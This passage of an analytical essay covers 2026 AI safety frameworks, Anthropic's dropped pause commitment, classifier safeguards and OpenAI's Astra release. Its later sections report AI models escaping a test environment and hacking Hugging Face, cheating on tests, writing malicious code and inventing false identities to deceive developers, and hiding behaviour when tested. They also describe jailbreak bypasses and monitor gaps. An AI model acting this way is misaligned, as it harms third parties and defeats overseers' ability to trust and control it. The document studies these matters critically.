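This arrangement gives people a reason to conclude that a model is less capable than it is. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, has said that its old pause commitment created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account suggests that the pressure exists even when nobody acts in bad faith.

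Outside testers only partly solve the problem. Irregular, Apollo and the British and American governments all tested GPT-5.3-Codex or its safeguards, but none of them had the job of judging whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

Self-reporting can also penalise companies that disclose more. Critics could accuse xAI because it published a bad score, and OpenAI because it explained how it read the rule. When Deep Think launched, Calvin complained that a company that discloses nothing may escape the scrutiny others get for disclosing risks.

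The disputes call for different remedies. An auditor would have added little in xAI's case, because 71.9 is clearly above the limit of 50. That case needed a penalty for exceeding the limit. Google's case needed someone with enough access to check which model was running. OpenAI's needed an outsider with the authority to interpret the rule before the launch.

Gallagher warns that auditing achieves little if companies write the standards. He prefers the approach used in financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too quickly for standards to be written into law. An expert body could revise its rules faster than a legislature, but it would depend on the companies for much of its knowledge. Hassabis has since asked for a US standards body with a similar role, according to *Demis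 Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) also announced a small experiment in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and several other organisations would test one of its Gemini Flash Lite models with questions that Google could not see. This prevents a company from training a model on the test, but Google still decides how a score affects a release.

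## Anthropic's promise to pause, and safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies can rewrite their own safety rules as well as judge whether they have kept them. On February 24, 2026, the same month as the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company dropped its 2023 promise to stop training or releasing models whenever it lacked the safeguards they needed, and gave competition as the main reason.

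In the cases so far, outsiders have had to infer what part rivals played, but here Anthropic stated it in writing. Anthropic removed a rule that might have forced it to hold back a later model, though it did not switch on any capability that day.

### How the policy worked from 2023

In the original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a capability threshold, it would apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

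One threshold was the ability to give significant help with biological or chemical weapons to people with only basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree. Another, which Anthropic added later, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The pause commitment followed from these thresholds, because if a model reached one before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could comply only by stopping. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

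The threat of having to stop was meant to make Anthropic build safeguards faster, and in one case it apparently did. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, as a precaution because it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's later rewrite, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without the policy, because the work needed help from people in many departments who had other priorities.

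Anthropic did not always follow its rules exactly. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

Anthropic narrowed the third level so that its security rules no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees able to steal one. That is plausible, but Anthropic eased the standard in the same month it took effect.

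### How the escape clause grew

The pause commitment always had an exception. Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", though losing customers to a careless rival would not have qualified. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

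Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The exception did not require a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe, so ordinary competition between companies building similar models could trigger it.

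In 2026, Karnofsky argued in Anthropic's defence that it had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. That describes version 2 well, but readers of version 1 had good reason to think that only an extraordinary threat would release Anthropic from its promise.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

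| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of biological or chemical weapons | Keep its current filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new and worse weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
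| Sabotage important work without being noticed | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish reports with outside review | Make strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and dangerous goals in the AI |

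Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones. Protection against theft by the most capable states, for example, is now only among the recommendations. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with more modest ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

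Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of public document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic intends to reach but calls "not hard commitments". By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had met two of these goals, launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were easy compared with securing a model against attacks by a state.

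Risk Reports, due every three to six months, set out how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. They cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

The only remaining promises to delay a model are in the appendix on competitors, and both depend on evidence about rivals. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will wait until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, it may stop waiting. This matches Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is.

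Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. In that case, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but does not promise to delay.

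The appendix does not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation. Anthropic uses this same situation to justify the rewrite, and it may be the most dangerous one.

The need for evidence weakens the promises further. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so strong evidence about every competitor would be hard to get, and without it Anthropic may go ahead. If every company adopted the same rule, they could all be careful and still go ahead, because none could prove its caution to the others. Anthropic responds that companies should invest in demonstrating their safety in ways that outsiders can check.

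Neither promise to delay applies yet. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. By version 3.4, in July 2026, Anthropic had changed the test so that a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays Anthropic's judgement that neither condition had been met by the summer.

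Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the situations it had listed. Anthropic corrected this reading five weeks later in version 3.1, and the current text says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This wording allows Anthropic to pause in those cases but does not require it to.

### Whether a lone pause would backfire

Anthropic argued that a company that pauses development to build safeguards while others continue might leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. It called this a collective action problem. It acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

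Anthropic also doubts that one company could meet the highest standards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross the thresholds requiring such security. He saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would have a similar effect.

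The two-company game partly supports the argument, since a company that holds back alone loses a lot and does not stop its rival. A long pause would be especially hard for a company with Anthropic's spending commitments.

However, the argument assumes that the other companies' speed is fixed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ways its work speeds them up: other developers train on its models' outputs and use Claude in their research, its ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the industry. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they fall behind, and sees a large effect on OpenAI. A pause by a leading company would then also slow its rivals somewhat. Nobody has measured how much, but a lone pause would probably do more good than Anthropic's argument implies.

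A pause might also persuade governments to act. Williams and Freund write that it would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not provoke the same reaction. Karnofsky, by contrast, expects that in the current political climate a company that stopped would look alarmist and would mainly help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

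Karnofsky's view rests on how hard it is to prove danger. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. A government is unlikely to restrict an industry on such evidence, though it might after a visible accident. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a promise.

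Karnofsky also disagrees with part of the official reasoning. He doesn't think the present race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity even if they could match it. If he is right, the case against pausing alone is stronger, but Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is less useful, because it takes effect only if every relevant competitor is careful.

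If companies cannot solve the problem alone, Anthropic has a strong reason to campaign for regulation. Williams and Freund think it is doing less than its own reasoning requires, though they recognise that the politics are difficult. Anthropic says that Washington has turned towards competitiveness and growth, and calls effective government action "a long-term project".

### The pressure to find a model harmless

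Karnofsky also argues that the pause commitment created pressure inside the company, because under the old policy the people who assessed a model's abilities could in effect decide whether Anthropic had to stop. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would suffer greatly and, in his view, the public would gain little. He felt the same pressure when the company judged whether its safeguards were on track.

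Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much room there was for such pressure. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that the model had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one.

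This does not show that anyone distorted the result. Anthropic had already promised to report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published that report the same day. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make the case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, so it did part of the required work anyway. And in May 2025 it had accepted stricter safeguards without proof that it needed them. Anthropic could manage those safeguards, however, while Karnofsky was worried about thresholds whose requirements could halt the company.

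Karnofsky's argument identifies a real problem but does not show that dropping the pause was the best solution. If a company has too much at stake to measure its own models fairly, it could have outsiders measure them and still commit to pausing. Anthropic instead dropped the pause and kept doing most of the measurement itself, partly because few outside organisations can do the work. But the pressure Karnofsky describes supports using independent testers as much as it supports weakening the promise.

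### Lost trust and GovAI's mixed verdict

Many people had taken the pause commitment as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the impression that the promise was firm. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but he objects to treating any loosening as dishonourable. He thinks a company should be able to fix a rule that turns out to be badly designed.

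The change could also spread to other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund fear that some will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. Karnofsky replies that he does not expect such a policy to slow any frontier company much, so he thinks little is lost if companies admit this. He hopes they will publish similar reports, which outsiders could then compare.

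Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would give it an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They prefer the last choice because they never thought a pause was likely and would rather a company be honest about what it will do.

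They do not think Anthropic offered enough in return. For example, it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Neither step would have required it to pause while rivals continued. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed information important for judging the risk. They conclude that whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

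### What the first Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside version 3.0 and asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review one part of it, although Anthropic's rules did not yet require an outside review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR still held this view in an updated review, after which it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

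METR said only that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, not that the risk was high. The finding carries some weight because METR had helped Karnofsky develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and had no obvious reason to be hostile. It also shows why outside review is useful, since without METR readers would have had little besides Anthropic's own assessment.

The second report, published on August 14, 2026, disclosed a more serious problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the filters introduced in May 2025 had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic, had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the usual logging.

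To look for misuse, Anthropic had a model search every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but also said other unknown gaps now seemed more likely. It corrected its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

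The gap was still open when Anthropic published version 3.0 and promised to maintain these protections whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund had counted the unchanged safeguards in the rewrite's favour, which was reasonable at the time. No published evidence connects the gap with competition, and it looks like carelessness. But it shows that even a promise that does not depend on rivals is reliable only if the company can check that it is keeping it.

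The August report also gives some evidence on whether Anthropic became more candid once unwelcome findings no longer required it to pause. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Senior staff had argued on both sides. Anthropic also disclosed a model for internal use that was somewhat more capable than any it had released. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but now credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing embarrassing mistakes.

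However, Anthropic kept changing the thresholds. Version 3.0 set one at AI that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, create new biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic changed this to AI that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project needs, saying this better tracked the danger. By August it thought its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new definition, according to The Next Web. The models might well have met the threshold under the old wording.

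Crossing it would only have required Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers, so fear of a pause cannot explain the change. The new wording may simply be better. But Mowshowitz worries that it leaves out other ways AI could help, and argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a model is about to test it.

Since April 2026, the trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's board has had the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The trust did not ask for one in August. An instance of Claude reviewed the draft and flagged one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. To its credit, Anthropic published the criticism, but a review by a company's own model is no substitute for an independent one.

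### Clauses about rivals at other companies

OpenAI added a condition about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

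OpenAI's clause is more permissive than Anthropic's first escape clause because a careless release is enough to trigger it. But it has a limit that Anthropic's current policy lacks, since Anthropic has not promised to stay more protective than the least careful company in a close race. Anthropic relies on procedure instead. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. If Anthropic also considers the risk from the industry's models high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

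Google DeepMind's framework was looser in its February 2025 version. The company described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how careless a rival would have to be before it relaxed a safeguard in response, or promise to announce it if it did.

Meta built the comparison with rivals into its risk thresholds. In its February 2025 framework, a model reached the highest risk level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same scenario possible, Meta could conclude that its own model did not uniquely enable it and so had not reached that level, in which case Meta would not need an exception.

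xAI's framework of August 2025 has the general passage about benefits that might outweigh the risks identified by a test. To use it, xAI would not have to prove anything about a competitor.

### How companies can lower their safeguards in turn

It makes sense to measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. If a dangerous recipe is already in every library, a chatbot that refuses to repeat it protects nobody. The measure becomes a problem when several companies each count only their own addition, because each company's release becomes part of the next one's baseline.

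Suppose companies A, B and C sell similar models, and 100 people a year try to use one for a serious attack. They all find and use the model with the weakest safeguards. At first each company blocks 95% of attempts, so five succeed. Filters annoy customers, so each company would like to loosen its own. Each allows itself any change that adds no more than two successful attacks to the number its rivals' models already make possible.

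| Who loosens | Share of attempts it now blocks | Successful attacks a year | Added by this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95% | 5 | 0 |
| A | 93% | 7 | 2 |
| B | 91% | 9 | 2 |
| C | 89% | 11 | 2 |
| A | 87% | 13 | 2 |
| B | 85% | 15 | 2 |
| C | 83% | 17 | 2 |

After two rounds, the number of successful attacks has more than tripled, although no company has broken its rule. Anthropic's requirement to report absolute risk is meant to expose this kind of increase, because the last company would have to report all 17 attacks, not just the two it added. The board and the trust could then refuse, but the policy sets no level of risk at which they must.

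OpenAI's condition would prevent the slide, because A could not loosen its filters when neither rival has weaker ones. But it works only if every company accepts it. Suppose a fourth company, D, has no such rule and blocks 80% of attempts. A, B and C may then each drop from 95% to 81% and still be more protective than D.

If every attacker finds D's model, 20 attacks succeed whether or not A, B and C loosen their filters. But some attackers will use whichever model they already know. If half of all attackers use D's model and the rest are spread evenly over the other three, 12.5 attacks succeed before A, B and C loosen their filters and 19.5 afterwards. Each of the three companies is responsible for only about 2.3 of the extra seven, and might decide that this is not a meaningful increase.

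The damage could also continue after D improved its filters. If D began blocking 95% of attempts, attackers would turn to the companies still blocking 81%, and 19 attacks would succeed instead of the original five. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to tighten its safeguards again when the careless rival improves.

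## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: holding back models that are strong at hacking

A company can release a dangerous model while limiting who can use it or what it can do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. Two months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, but blocked its most dangerous abilities. In August, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra for similar reasons. It began releasing the model 27 days after its first warning and limited the strongest hacking functions to approved users.

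Hacking ability is hard to restrict because defenders do much of the same work as attackers. For example, defenders write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, to find out how serious the flaw is. A company that blocks its model from doing any of this work makes attacks harder, but it also deprives defenders of the model's help.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too disruptive to release publicly with existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic let a handful of organisations use the model to find and repair software weaknesses, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and even Google, a direct competitor.

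A staged release like this gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. It does less for organisations outside the programme, such as a small hospital with old software. It may also be good publicity. *Behold Mythos!* notes that some observers suspected Anthropic of stressing the danger to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. That suspicion is hard to test, because a sincere warning can also attract customers.

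On June 9, Anthropic launched one new model in two configurations. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners and put Fable 5, which has more, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the hacking safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

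### How Fable 5 passes requests to a weaker model

Fable 5's filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, check both requests and answers. If a classifier detects a potentially dangerous task, the system stops Fable 5 from answering, passes the request to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. The user therefore gets an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal.

Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups:

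| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
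| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The mistaken blocks are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets the classifiers to catch requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent, and someone who fools a classifier slightly may reach only the harmless material inside the margin.

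According to The Hacker News (2026), the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks in an internal test, but the test did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. One outside partner found that the model did not comply with any harmful single-message requests, even when testers used 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a patient attacker, who could spread a task over many messages.

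Even an accurate classifier can inconvenience many people, because attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers. A loose setting blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, while a strict setting blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The strict setting stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones.

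### What the blocks cost, and which ones Anthropic loosened

Fable 5's safeguards restricted biologists more than most users. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions, including many about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and diverted them to another model. On August 7, it introduced a more precise classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then, diverted questions went to a newer model, Opus 5.

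Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, according to Anthropic. The company points out that much legitimate research looks dangerous. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers fuller access, which would then depend on who is asking instead of what they ask.

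Anthropic did not wait for more precise classifiers because it estimated that doing so would delay the general release by weeks or months. In this case, hurrying made the safeguards stricter, since a broad filter takes less time to build than a precise one.

Hurry also led Anthropic to launch Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that limited how much the model would help with AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it reversed the policy a day after the launch. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one could be narrower, it said, and had let the company "ship quickly with very few false positives". Anthropic called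 this the wrong trade-off and promised to show users whenever it diverted a request for help with AI research.

These explanations are good evidence that Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, but Anthropic doesn't mention a rival in any of them. Anthropic says it wanted to get the model to as many users as possible, which a company without competitors might also want. The limit on AI research could have slowed rivals that use Claude in their own work, though Anthropic presented it as a safety measure.

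### A limit that moves with rivals' models

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

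Anthropic responded that the method had revealed nothing special. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also diverts more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Over the summer, Anthropic tightened its safeguards against hacking and loosened those for biology.

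Anthropic's defence relied on marginal risk, and so do its safeguards. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but is willing to let it find the rest. Whenever a rival releases a stronger model, Fable 5 is therefore allowed to find more flaws, even if Fable 5 has not changed.

Anthropic illustrates the principle with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. On its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a method that made a model reveal Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would have rated as severe. The same method would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. That is reasonable for a flaw that defenders have had years to repair, but less reassuring for one that a rival's model learned to find last week, since defenders may not have caught up. If several companies set limits this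 way, each release can justify loosening the limits on the next, as with the invented companies A, B and C.

### What OpenAI means by Critical

OpenAI describes its highest level of danger by what a model can do, whatever rivals' models can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity, in many well-protected real systems, without human help.
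- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Models at the lower High level, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, may still need human direction.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Such a model could do serious damage from inside the company while it is still being developed, either because its aims are misaligned or because it takes a forbidden shortcut to finish a task.

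OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used web browser, and stepped in only for safety and to check the results. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

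An outside test gave a more mixed result. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although it could have used Irregular's result to argue for a lower rating. It had been less cautious with GPT-5.3-Codex, when it resolved doubts about the model's autonomy in its own favour.

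### What OpenAI actually paused

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, recounts. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was developing it at the time. The main steps over the following weeks were:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
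| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Began the staged release |

In its August 7 statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. The rules required isolated test environments, limited network access, and automatic monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*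 (2026). The article suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning for OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early findings about Astra. On September 1, OpenAI wrote only that the pause had followed the incident. It has not said when the pause began. The reason for the pause affects how much credit the framework deserves, because an attack on another company would probably have forced a pause even at a company with no framework.

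The large training run that OpenAI paused was for future versions of Astra, so the pause slowed those models more than the one OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI resumed the run on August 28, six days before it released Astra, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experiments remained on hold.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new rules added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and said the security work had delayed its research. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are supposed to stop the activity.

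By OpenAI's own account, these protections arrived late. Before July, it focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. It added the missing coverage only after its models had attacked someone. OpenAI also did not learn that Astra might be Critical until it tested a model it had already built, so the extra protection that the framework requires during development could not have been in place throughout.

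### The safeguards that OpenAI said justified release

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions on its own. To reduce misuse, it trained the model to refuse disguised requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. With Sol the chance would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also runs filters that can block an answer when the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI hired four private firms to attack the combined defences and reported that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria for a serious one. Its own automated searches did find new jailbreaks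 that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

The company also gave some users more access than others. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra went first to customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, then to a select group, and was due to reach the paid versions of ChatGPT later. Ordinary users can ask it to review code or repair flaws, but not to write sample exploits. Approved defenders can also ask for sample exploits under a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue.

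When OpenAI tested requests for sample exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of them under the standard setting and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI had therefore switched most of this ability off for the public and on for approved users. Criminals who took over an approved account would get most of it too, so OpenAI requires extra account security from individuals who use Daybreak Blue.

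Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses. A second monitoring system, which looks for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, can also mistakenly stop long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user can review the flagged action and may be able to continue, but in software that another company has built on Astra, the task ends.

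This second system runs alongside Astra's work, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes. It also cannot pause some requests from other companies' software, because it cannot connect them into a single conversation.

### Whether OpenAI's tests could show that Astra was safe

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. The company had built traps based on the Hugging Face incident. These gave a model a very hard hacking test and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many warnings of more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

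However, Astra often recognised that it was being tested. The evaluation group Apollo Research therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence either way, according to the AI publication Transformer. The fall to zero did not reassure Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. He thought OpenAI might have removed particular bad behaviours without changing whatever caused them.

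Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own simulation of that summer's incidents and got a worse result. Astra wrote malicious code and invented false identities to trick software developers into accepting it, sometimes after being clearly told not to use the internet. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so it might behave better in a real one. But models from other companies had wrongly believed they were in a fake setting during real incidents.

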